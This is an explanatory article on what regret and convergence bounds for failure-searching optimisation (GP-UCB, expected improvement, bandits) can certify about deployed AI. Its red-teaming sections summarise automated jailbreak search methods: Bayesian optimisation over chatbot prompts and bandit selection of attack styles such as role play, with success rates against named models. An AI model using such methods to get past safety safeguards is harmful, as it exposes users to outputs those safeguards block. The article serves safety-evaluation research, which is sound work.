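# What regret and convergence bounds for test search do and do not promise about deployed AI

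## Testing an AI system by searching for its worst behaviour

Test search uses an optimisation algorithm to look for an AI system's failures. The algorithm proposes an input, and the tester runs the system on it and scores how bad the result was. The algorithm then uses all the scores so far to propose the next input. Engineers have long used this method on simulated cars and aircraft, and researchers now also use it on language models.

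Searching for failures can take fewer tests than sampling questions at random, since most random questions are ones the system handles well. This matters because a language model can take seconds to write each reply, and a person or another model then has to grade it. Some search algorithms also come with theorems, known as regret or convergence bounds, that limit how far the worst case found can be from the worst case that exists. With such a theorem, a tester could treat even a search that found no failures as evidence of safety. But the theorems make assumptions about the system that may not hold for a deployed language model.

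### Turning failures into a maximum

Take a chatbot whose developer worries about one kind of harmful reply, say encouragement to stop taking prescribed medicine. The developer first fixes the set of inputs that the search may try, for instance a pool of 100,000 user messages. This is the search domain, written $\mathcal{X}$. A grading model reads the reply to each message $x$ and gives it a severity score $f(x)$ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as it gets). The developer decides that a reply counts as a failure from 0.8 upwards, which makes 0.8 the failure threshold $\lambda$. The failing inputs are then the set

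$$\mathcal{X}_\lambda = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \ge \lambda\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8.$$

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from Google DeepMind, defines failures in this way. The set of failures is non-empty exactly when the maximum of $f$ over the domain is at least 0.8. Whether a failing message exists therefore depends on how high $f$ goes, and optimisation algorithms are built to find the high points of a function that can be evaluated only one point at a time.

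The definition of $f$ has to account for randomness, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random and the same message can score differently on two tries. The tester can switch the randomness off, as Huang and colleagues did for the model they tested, or define $f(x)$ as the average score over many replies and treat each reply's score as a noisy measurement of that average. Averaging can hide rare bad replies. If a message draws a reply scored 1 once in fifty tries and replies scored 0.1 otherwise, its average is about 0.12, far below the threshold.

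### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for functions that take a lot of time or other resources to evaluate. It starts with a few random tests and then repeats a short loop.

The loop first fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untried input $x$, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score $\mu_t(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$, where $t$ is the number of tests already run. It makes these predictions using a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function supplied by the tester that sets how strongly the scores of two inputs should resemble each other. The kernel's value is high for two messages that ask for the same thing in slightly different words, and low for a message about medicine and one about football.

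A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that before any testing the model predicts 0.3 for every message, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the first test comes back at 0.7. If the kernel gives an untried message a correlation of 0.9 with the tested one, its prediction rises to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66 and its uncertainty shrinks to about 0.09. With a correlation of 0.1 the prediction only moves to 0.34, and the uncertainty stays at almost 0.2. For many tests at once the formula is

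$$\mu_t(x) = m(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i(x)\,\bigl(y_i - m(x_i)\bigr), \qquad w(x) = (K + s^2 I)^{-1}\,\kappa(x),$$

where $m$ is the prediction before testing and $y_i$ is the score of the $i$-th tested input $x_i$. The weights $w_i(x)$ come from the kernel: $\kappa(x)$ lists its values between $x$ and each tested input, $K$ is the table of its values between the tested inputs themselves, $s^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, the new prediction is the old one plus a weighted sum of the surprises so far.

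Everything the search infers about untried inputs therefore depends on the kernel, and text has no obvious kernel. A common choice is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Huang and colleagues also offer a kernel that ignores wording and uses other models' results on the same questions. If models that fail question A also tend to fail question B, the kernel gives A and B a high similarity.

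The search then chooses its next test using an acquisition function, which gives every candidate a number that combines its predicted score with its uncertainty. One popular rule, the upper confidence bound, is $\mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x)$, where a larger $\beta$ favours unexplored inputs. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score so far is 0.62, message A has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and message B has a predicted score of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.20. B has the lower predicted score, but its greater uncertainty gives it an expected improvement of about 0.034, against 0.012 for A, so a search using this rule tries B.

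The tester runs the chosen message, grades the reply, adds the result to the data and refits the model. The tester repeats these steps until the budget runs out or, if one failure is enough, until a score crosses the threshold.

### Falsification of control systems

Control engineers call this kind of search falsification, because it aims to break ("falsify") a stated requirement. They derive the severity score from the requirement itself. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual measure, robustness, which is positive when a simulated run satisfies the requirement and negative when it does not. Its size gives the margin. If a car must stay below 120 km/h, a run that peaks at 100 has a robustness of 20, and a run that peaks at 125 has a robustness of −5. Engineers minimise robustness, which is the same as maximising a severity score equal to the negative of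 robustness, with the threshold at zero.

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) compared several such searches on standard benchmarks, with 20 runs per method and at most 1,000 simulations per run. For one requirement on a simulated automatic transmission with 40 input parameters, plain Bayesian optimisation found no violation in any of its 20 runs. A variant that fits its Gaussian process only in a small region around the current best point found a violation in all 20, after about 200 simulations on average. According to the paper, uncertainty in high dimensions is greatest at the edges of the domain, so plain Bayesian optimisation kept testing there, while the failures lay elsewhere.

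The ranking reversed on a two-parameter problem designed to mislead optimisers, where the failures are in a corner. Plain Bayesian optimisation found them in every run, while one version of the local variant missed them in all 20. On either problem, someone who used only the wrong method would have run thousands of simulations without seeing a violation.

The score also has to show how close a passing test came to failing. One requirement specified which gear the transmission should be in at each time, and its robustness took one constant value when the requirement was met and another when it was broken. The model therefore had no information about which passing tests were closer to failing, and the best method broke the requirement in 9 of 20 runs.

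### Red teaming of language models

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before other people do. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop above to chatbots far weaker than today's. The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a conversational model with three billion parameters. A classifier scored the offensiveness of each exchange from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as a failure. The search domain was a pool of ready-made user messages. One pool held a million messages written by the language model Bloom, and others held between 63,000 and 116,000 messages taken from dialogue datasets. A second version of the method could also replace words in a pool message, which makes the domain much larger. The kernel compared sentence embeddings.

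Each method had 20,000 queries. On the Bloom pool, 0.8% of randomly chosen messages drew an offensive reply. Search within the pool raised that to 10.3%, and search with word replacement raised it to 39.1%. Lee and colleagues also ran the test after removing every offensive message from the pool, since such messages might draw offensive replies easily. Random choice then succeeded 0.6% of the time, and the strongest version of their search succeeded 15.6% of the time.

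These gains are large, but the problem is slightly different from the one that regret bounds describe. Lee and colleagues wanted many varied failures, so they penalised wording that overlapped with failures already found. When computing expected improvement, they also capped earlier scores at the failure threshold, so that one very bad reply would not raise the score the next test had to beat. The method collects failures without specifically searching for the worst one. The paper's main text contains no regret bound.

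The ProEval search has a similar aim. Its acquisition rule discards every input for which $\mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x)$ falls below the threshold, then tests the most uncertain of the rest. In runs of 100 tests each, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers to 48% of the reasoning puzzles the search chose, compared with 17.3% of those chosen at random. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about their estimate of the model's average score, but they give no guarantee about the search for failures.

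Several red-teaming tools from 2025 and 2026 make a coarser choice, selecting a style of attack, such as role play or slang, and leaving an attacker model to write the actual message. They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payout rates must divide a limited number of plays between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. Each style of attack corresponds to one machine.

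*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compares three bandit rules for choosing among seven attack strategies. Epsilon-greedy usually uses the strategy that has been most successful so far and otherwise picks one at random. The upper confidence bound rule adds to each strategy's success rate a bonus that shrinks as the strategy gets more tries. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each strategy and uses the strategy with the highest draw. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, epsilon-greedy succeeded in 57% of attempts, the upper confidence bound rule in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%, compared with 29% for simple rotation through the strategies.

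Other tools choose from different sets of options. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that chooses among combinations of a harmful request and one or more tactics. With two tactics per request, there are already more than eight trillion combinations. For each trial, the tool draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network picks one by Thompson sampling. Over 10,000 single-tactic trials against Llama-3-70B, its more aggressive setting succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random combination. Another tool, *REPRO* (October 2026), ranks strategies by their accumulated successes against each family of models.

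On regret these papers offer little. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, come closest. Their tool chooses among ten attack styles, and they define its cumulative regret after $T$ attempts as

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\right],$$

where $X_t$ is the reward of attempt $t$ and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best style. They appeal to general bandit theory for the number of queries needed, and state no bound of their own. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) likewise measures regret against the single best attack in hindsight. Horal and colleagues present their planner without a regret bound, and the main text of Zymet and colleagues has none either.

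Even a proved bound of this type would not help much with the worst case, because $\mu^*$ is an average over all the messages that a style produces. A style that triggers a mild lapse 60% of the time scores higher than one that triggers a catastrophe 1% of the time, and a tool that used only the first style would have zero regret without ever sending the worst message in the domain.

### Three claims a tester may want to make

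To support the claim "we found a failure", a tester needs only one input and a check of the reply. If a message to the example chatbot scores 0.93 and a person who reads the reply agrees that it is harmful, the claim holds even if the kernel was poor. The main risk is that the grader is wrong. The judge that Horal and colleagues chose for malicious code had a precision of 0.88, so about one in eight of the conversations it flagged was a false alarm. Lee and colleagues warn of the same problem with their classifier and suggest a stricter threshold or human graders.

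The claim "no failure exists in this domain" covers every input in the domain, including those the search never tried. A single failure refutes it, but a search that finds none does not establish it, as the transmission benchmark shows. Pedrielli and colleagues call falsification methods "best-effort" for this reason, and treat what to conclude when a search finds no failure as an open question. To support the claim, a tester also needs either a regret bound whose assumptions are true of the system or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set.

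Whether failures are rare in use depends on which inputs users send, so a tester must state the failure rate under a particular probability distribution over inputs, called the reference distribution. Test search deliberately departs from this distribution to find failures. BlenderBot-3B failed on 0.8% of random messages from the Bloom pool and on 10.3% of those the search picked from the same pool. Only the 0.8% figure estimates a failure rate in use, and only for users whose messages resemble those in the pool. Random sampling is the natural way to test a claim that failures are rare, and it can support that claim even when failures are known to exist.

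The literature on safety-critical systems separates falsification, which searches for a failure, from estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists the two as distinct tasks and notes that formal verification may be impossible for complex systems. Papers on red teaming mostly report attack success rates, which are easy to misread as failure rates in deployment.

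Suppose the developer of the example chatbot runs 500 tests and the highest score is 0.71. All 500 messages passed because they scored below 0.8, but some of the other 99,500 might not. If the developer could show that the highest score in the whole pool is less than 0.09 above 0.71, every message would pass. A regret bound is an attempt to quantify that gap.

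## What regret and convergence bounds state, and how they are proved

The gap that the chatbot's developer needs to limit, between the highest score in the domain and the highest score found, is called the simple regret. After tests on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$S_T = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x) - \max_{t \le T} f(x_t).$$

Most theorems bound a different quantity, the cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall of every test:

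$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x) - f(x_t)\Bigr).$$

Suppose the highest score in the pool is 0.90 and four tests score 0.30, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.40. The shortfalls are 0.60, 0.40, 0.19 and 0.50, so the cumulative regret is 1.69 and the simple regret is 0.19. The smallest shortfall cannot exceed the average, so $S_T \le R_T/T$, and dividing a bound on cumulative regret by $T$ gives a bound on simple regret. The proofs bound cumulative regret first because they work by adding up shortfalls, even though a tester has no reason to mind that some tests drew harmless replies.

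When scores are noisy, the tester cannot be sure which tested input has the highest true score. Some papers, such as *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026), therefore define simple regret using the input that the algorithm reports as its best guess. Under either definition, the regret depends on the unknown maximum, so the tester cannot measure it and needs a theorem to bound it.

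### The GP-UCB theorem

GP-UCB is Bayesian optimisation with the upper confidence bound rule. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first proof of how fast its regret shrinks. In their notation the multiplier on the uncertainty is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, and it grows slowly during the search:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad \beta_t = 2\log\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}.$$

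Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of inputs in the domain, and $\delta$ is the highest chance the tester will accept that the guarantee is wrong. For the pool of 100,000 messages, with $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier at the 500th test is about 7.4.

The theorem assumes that the score function $f$ is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process that the algorithm uses. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every number of tests $T$ at once,

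$$R_T \le \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1 + s^{-2})},$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance and $\gamma_T$ is the information gain, the most that $T$ tests could reveal about $f$. Dividing by $T$ shows that the simple regret is at most $\sqrt{C\beta_T\gamma_T/T}$. This shrinks towards zero if $\beta_T\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

### The proof

The first step is to build a confidence band around the model's predictions. Given the results so far, the true score of each input has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. The chance that it lies more than $c$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Srinivas and colleagues add up this chance over all inputs and rounds, and choose $\beta_t$ so that the total is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true score therefore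 lies within $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ of its prediction in every round.

The second step uses the rule for choosing tests. Suppose message A has a predicted score of 0.5 and a band from 0.2 to 0.8, message B has a band from 0.5 to 0.7, and no other band reaches above 0.8. The search tests A, which has the highest upper limit. If the band is correct, no message in the pool can score above 0.8, and A cannot score below 0.2. The shortfall of this test is therefore at most 0.6, the full width of A's band. In general,

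$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t),$$

where $x^*$ is the worst input in the domain. The search can have a large shortfall only when it tests an input about which it was very uncertain.

The third step shows that this cannot go on for long, because testing an uncertain input teaches the model a lot. The information gained from the tests is exactly

$$I_T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\bigl(1 + s^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\bigr),$$

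and by definition it cannot exceed $\gamma_T$. A little algebra turns this into a limit on the sum of the squared uncertainties, and so on the squared shortfalls, which add up to at most $C\beta_T\gamma_T$. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of $T$ numbers is at most $T$ times the sum of their squares. This gives $R_T^2 \le C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T$, which is the theorem.

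### What information gain measures

The formula for information gain is

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\bigl(I + s^{-2}K\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the table of kernel values between the $T$ inputs. Two extreme cases show what it depends on. Take a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 100 tests. If all inputs are so alike that testing one is as good as testing any other, the tests together yield about 4.6 units of information, since later tests mostly confirm the first. If the kernel treats all inputs as unrelated, every test is as informative as the first, and the total is about 231.

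In the second case the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The information gain is $\frac{T}{2}\log(1 + s^{-2})$, so the bound on average regret is $2\sqrt{\beta_T}$, which is the width of the band before any testing. A regret bound is therefore informative only because of the assumption, built into the kernel, that inputs resemble each other.

Finding the exact maximum $\gamma_T$ over sets of inputs is computationally hard, so Srinivas and colleagues bound it using a greedy procedure that always picks the most uncertain input. This procedure gains at least 63% of the maximum, so multiplying its total by 1.58 gives an upper limit on $\gamma_T$. The procedure never uses the scores, so a tester can calculate this limit before running the system.

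### A fixed score function with a bounded norm

A developer may object that a chatbot's severity score $f$ is not a random draw. Srinivas and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that treats $f$ as one fixed function with a limited RKHS norm, which measures how rough $f$ is relative to the kernel. Suppose two messages score 0.05 and 0.95. If the kernel value between them is 0.1, a function with a norm of about 0.95 can fit both scores. If the kernel value is 0.99, any function that fits them has a norm of at least about 6.4, because two nearly identical inputs have very different scores.

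Neither version implies the other. On a continuous domain, a random draw from a Gaussian process with one of the usual kernels is so rough that its RKHS norm is infinite, so the second version does not cover it. The first version holds for most functions that the Gaussian process could produce, while the second holds for every function within the norm limit.

The proof changes only in its first step. Since $f$ is no longer random, the model's error has to come from the noise and from the roughness of $f$. The original band for this case was extremely wide. For an information gain of 10, a norm limit of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, it extends about 1,500 standard deviations either side of the prediction at the 500th test. Later work, which Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, summarise, reduced it to

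$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \Bigl(B + \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{2\gamma_t + 2\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr)\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $B$ is the limit on the norm and $R$ measures the size of the noise. With $R = s$ and the same numbers as before, the multiplier is about 6.

The multiplier still contains $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$ because each input the search picks depends on earlier noise. This raises the regret bound for GP-UCB from order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ to order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. If the tester fixes all inputs in advance, a multiplier that grows only logarithmically is enough for suitable kernels. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that such a multiplier is not always enough for adaptive searches. For one specially built kernel, they construct a search that uses past noise to mislead the model, so that with probability at least 6/11 the model's error at a chosen point is of the same order as the band above. It is still unknown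 whether the two most common kernels, the squared exponential and Matérn, allow a narrower band.

### What the theorems assume

The two versions share most of their assumptions. In the list below, (a) is the version with a random score function and (b) the version with a fixed one.

1. The score function does not change. Every test measures the same $f$, and the guarantee is about that $f$ alone.
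2. The tester fixes the search domain in advance. It is a finite set or a closed, bounded region of $d$-dimensional space, and the guarantee covers no input outside it.
3. The tester knows the right kernel before the search starts, scaled so that no input has a prior variance above 1. The theorems do not cover a kernel that the tester keeps refitting to the results.
4. The score function suits the kernel. In (a) it is a random draw from the Gaussian process with that kernel. In (b) its RKHS norm is at most $B$.
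5. In (b), the tester knows a valid $B$, because the algorithm needs it to set the width of the band.
6. The noise averages to zero whatever happened earlier, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known size. Version (a) requires independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance.
7. In each round, the tester finds the input with the highest upper limit in the whole domain.
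8. The tester uses the multiplier that the theorem prescribes.
9. On a continuous domain, (a) also needs random draws whose slopes are very unlikely to be steep. This holds for the squared exponential kernel and the smoother Matérn kernels ($\nu > 2$, in the notation below).

Practitioners often break assumption 8. Srinivas and colleagues found in their experiments that GP-UCB did better with $\beta_t$ divided by five. Such a search may well find worse behaviour sooner, but the theorem no longer applies.

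### How fast the guarantee improves

The squared exponential kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still resemble each other. It describes extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernels have an extra parameter $\nu$, and lower values of it allow rougher functions. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, settled how information gain grows for both, up to constant factors:

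$$\gamma_T \asymp \frac{(\log T)^{d+1}}{(\log\log T)^d} \;\;\text{(squared exponential)}, \qquad \gamma_T \asymp T^{\,d/(2\nu + d)} \;\;\text{(Matérn)}.$$

For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$ in two dimensions, the exponent is 0.29, compared with 0.55 in the original analysis by Srinivas and colleagues. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) had already reached nearly the same rates, but according to Janz and colleagues, its proof relied on a property that nobody had verified for either kernel.

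With these rates, the standard version (b) bound for GP-UCB is useful for Matérn kernels only when $d < 2\nu$. For $\nu = 2.5$, that means at most four dimensions. In five or more, $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ grows at least as fast as $T$, so the bound on average regret never shrinks. Other algorithms avoid this problem by collecting data in stages, so that the inputs within a stage do not depend on that stage's noise. Their regret is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, ignoring logarithms. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) reaches a near-optimal rate with a search closer to GP-UCB, assuming normally distributed noise.

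No algorithm can guarantee regret much below $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ in version (b). *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T \gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed, bounded domain, any algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$ on some function within the norm limit. The proof uses a family of functions that peak in different places, with peaks so low that $T$ noisy tests can hardly distinguish any of these functions from a flat one.

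The number of dimensions matters most in practice. The table shows how many times more tests a tester needs to halve the guaranteed regret for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 2.5$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The noisy column uses the $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ rate. The noiseless column assumes the tester has switched off the system's randomness. It uses Bull's result, cited in *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026), that the best possible simple regret after $N$ noiseless tests is of order $N^{-\nu/d}$.

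| Dimensions | Noisy scores | Noiseless scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 100 | 4 trillion times | 1 trillion times |

Sentence embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. For the squared exponential kernel, $d$ appears only in the exponent of a logarithm, so the bound grows slowly with the number of tests, but it is still large at realistic budgets. For 1,000 tests in 10 dimensions, the expression above comes to about 2.4 million. Information gain can never exceed a modest multiple of the number of tests, so the slow growth does not yet help at this budget.

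This problem eventually goes away for a finite pool, because the pool's information gain ends up growing only logarithmically. But if the messages in the pool are mostly dissimilar, that happens only once the number of tests exceeds the size of the pool, by which point the tester could have run every message.

*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) extends the regret analysis to six families of kernels. The rate depends on how quickly a kernel's Fourier transform decays at high frequencies, which is a measure of smoothness. For three families, including the squared exponential, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the other three, including Matérn, the exponent of $T$ increases with dimension. The paper also compares kernel methods with an algorithm that uses only local smoothness and fits simple curves to nearby points.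 The local algorithm's guarantee is at least as good for every family, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so a Gaussian process brings no better worst-case rate than smoothness alone would give.

Version (a) allows faster rates, because a random function is usually easier to search than the worst one. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that the regret of ordinary GP-UCB grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. A typical random function has one clear highest peak, and the search soon concentrates its tests there. Nearby tests add little new information, so the total information gained stays far below $\gamma_T$.

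The smoothness condition is $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$. With $\nu = 2.5$ it holds only in one dimension, and ten dimensions need $\nu$ of at least about 4.3. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the condition, and its key lemma also applies to GP-UCB. Iwazaki's bound also contains unspecified constants that depend on features of $f$, such as the height difference between its highest and second-highest peaks, and a tester who has not found the highest peak cannot know these constants.

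### Expected improvement and imperfect maximisation

Expected improvement, the other acquisition rule described earlier, is very popular, but its theory took longer to develop. In 2009, Srinivas and colleagues could cite a proof that a search using it converges, but not a proof of how fast. Bull proved convergence rates for noiseless scores in 2011. For noisy scores, researchers mostly proved bounds for modified versions of the rule.

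Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, gave the first cumulative regret bounds for the unmodified expected improvement rule with noise, assuming a random score function. The result depends on how the search defines the best score so far, which a new test has to beat. If it is the best value of the model's prediction, either over the whole domain or over the tested inputs, the average regret goes to zero. For the squared exponential kernel, the cumulative regret is then at most of order $T^{3/4}$ times a power of $\log T$. At that rate, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many tests, compared with four times at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. If the search instead uses the best noisy observation, which one lucky measurement can make too high, Wang and colleagues prove only that either the cumulative regret grows more slowly than $T$ or a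 noisy version of the simple regret shrinks fast.

Most software adds a small constant to the kernel table to keep the calculation stable. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) proves that average regret still goes to zero with this constant if the scores are noiseless and have a norm of at most $B$. None of these results covers the red-teaming search of Lee, Lee and colleagues, which used a modified rule.

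Assumption 7 is easy to meet for a pool of 100,000 messages, because a computer can calculate the upper limit for each of them. It is much harder when the search may write new text. Kim, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*, worked out what happens when the search only finds a fairly good candidate. They measure accuracy in round $t$ as the acquisition value of the chosen input divided by the highest available value. If $M_T$ is the sum of the worst-case shortfalls from perfect accuracy, the regret in version (b) is of order

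$$\gamma_T\sqrt{T} + M_T\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

An optimiser that always reaches 90% of the best value has $M_T = 0.1\,T$, so the second term grows faster than $T$ and the guarantee is lost. To keep the guarantee, the optimiser has to become more accurate as the search goes on.

Kim and colleagues show that a simple method achieves this. In round $t$, the search draws $t$ candidates at random from the domain and tests the most promising one. This adds a term of order $T^{(d-1)/d}$ to the regret bound, ignoring logarithms. In ten dimensions, halving that term's contribution to average regret takes about 1,000 times as many tests. On six standard test functions with two to six dimensions, random candidates did about as well as more elaborate optimisers. Those runs drew $100t$ candidates in round $t$ and used a smaller multiplier than the theorem requires.

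### Convergence without a rate

Engineers also search for failures with methods that have no regret bound of this kind. Simulated annealing moves randomly from input to input and accepts less severe inputs more rarely as the search goes on. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs from a probability distribution, refits the distribution to the most severe ones, and repeats. Tree search builds an input step by step and runs more tests on promising branches.

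Mathematicians have proved convergence theorems for versions of all three. For simulated annealing on a finite domain, the chance of ending at a global maximum approaches one if the probability of accepting worse inputs falls slowly enough. The theorems for the other two require conditions on how the distribution changes or how the search explores the branches. We can't tell from convergence in the limit how close a search is to success after 500 tests.

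Picking inputs uniformly at random also converges. If one message in a pool of 100,000 is a failure, a tester who keeps drawing messages at random with replacement will eventually find it with probability one. After 500 draws, the chance of having missed it is still 99.5%, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300,000 draws. A convergence theorem therefore does not show that a method is better than random testing.

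Rates written in order notation have a milder form of the same weakness, because they omit the constant factor. Iwazaki's $\sqrt{T}$ rate describes how regret grows, but it is not enough to calculate a bound for a budget of 500 tests. The original GP-UCB theorem is enough, because its constant $C$ is explicit, the tester chooses $\delta$, and the greedy procedure gives an upper limit on $\gamma_T$.

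## From a regret bound to a claim that no failure was missed

The developer of the example chatbot can turn a bound on regret into a limit on the worst case. The simple regret never exceeds the average regret $R_T/T$, so

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{t \le T} f(x_t) + \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

Suppose the highest score found in the pool is 0.55, and a theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the average regret is at most 0.1. Then, with the same probability, no message in the pool scores above 0.65, so the pool contains no failures, which start at 0.8. If the theorem only guaranteed an average regret of at most 0.3, a message could score as high as 0.85, and the pool might still contain a failure. If the scores are noisy, the developer has to replace the measured 0.55 with an upper limit on that message's true score.

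We can calculate from the GP-UCB theorem how many tests guarantee a gap of 0.1. The calculation uses the prior standard deviation of 0.2 from the earlier example and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. It also assumes that the kernel treats all 100,000 messages as interchangeable, which makes the information gain as low as it can be. Even then, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 2,700 tests. This is far more than necessary, since one or two tests should be enough to learn about messages that all behave alike.

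### Clearing the domain with the confidence band

The developer can reach a verdict much sooner by looking at the confidence band itself. If the band is correct, every true score lies below its upper limit. The whole domain is therefore free of failures if, in any round $t$,

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Bigl(\mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\Bigr) < \lambda.$$

This check requires no extra computation, because GP-UCB already computes the highest upper limit to choose its next test. When the messages are interchangeable, a single test with a score of 0.55 lowers the upper limit for the whole pool to about 0.66, and the developer can stop.

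The band never needs more tests than the regret bound. Write $U_t$ for the highest upper limit in round $t$. If the band is correct, the second step of the GP-UCB proof gives

$$U_t \le f(x_t) + 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

Averaging over all rounds shows that the lowest $U_t$ is at most the worst score found plus the average band width. The proof of the GP-UCB theorem bounds this average width. So if the regret bound is small enough to clear the domain after $T$ tests, the band has cleared it by then.

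The regret bound is still useful for planning. The developer can calculate it before the first test, and it gives a budget that is sure to be large enough for any score function that meets the assumptions. After testing, the developer bases any certification on the band.

Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, used the band in this way to test simulated robots. Their safety margin is the robustness measure described earlier, and their search tests the conditions where the band's lower limit is lowest. They prove that if this lowest limit is above zero, the robot is safe under every condition in the domain with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm.

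Their paper also shows that the band can fail to contain the true margin. Many requirements combine several conditions, such as "if the battery is below 30%, stay below 3 metres". The combined margin is the largest or smallest of several smooth functions, so it has kinks where one function overtakes another. In a one-dimensional example, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian process to such a margin after five random tests. The true margin lay partly outside the 95% band, and the search settled on a point that was not a failure, although a failure existed. Over 15 repetitions of 50 tests each, the search missed the worst point five times. When they modelled each smooth function separately and combined the bands afterwards, the search found it every time, usually within about five tests. A developer who trusted a band like the one in the failed runs could wrongly conclude that a domain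 contains no failures.

Even with a correct band, clearing a pool of messages requires tests close to every message. At the 500th test the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is about 7.4. A message with a predicted score of 0.3 is 0.5 below the threshold, so its uncertainty has to fall from 0.2 to below 0.5/7.4, or about 0.07. A single noiseless test on another message is enough only if the kernel gives the two messages a correlation of at least about 0.94. For a message with a predicted score of 0.7, the correlation has to be about 0.998. So 500 tests may be enough for a pool made up of 500 groups of close paraphrases, but if most messages have no close neighbour, almost every message needs its own test.

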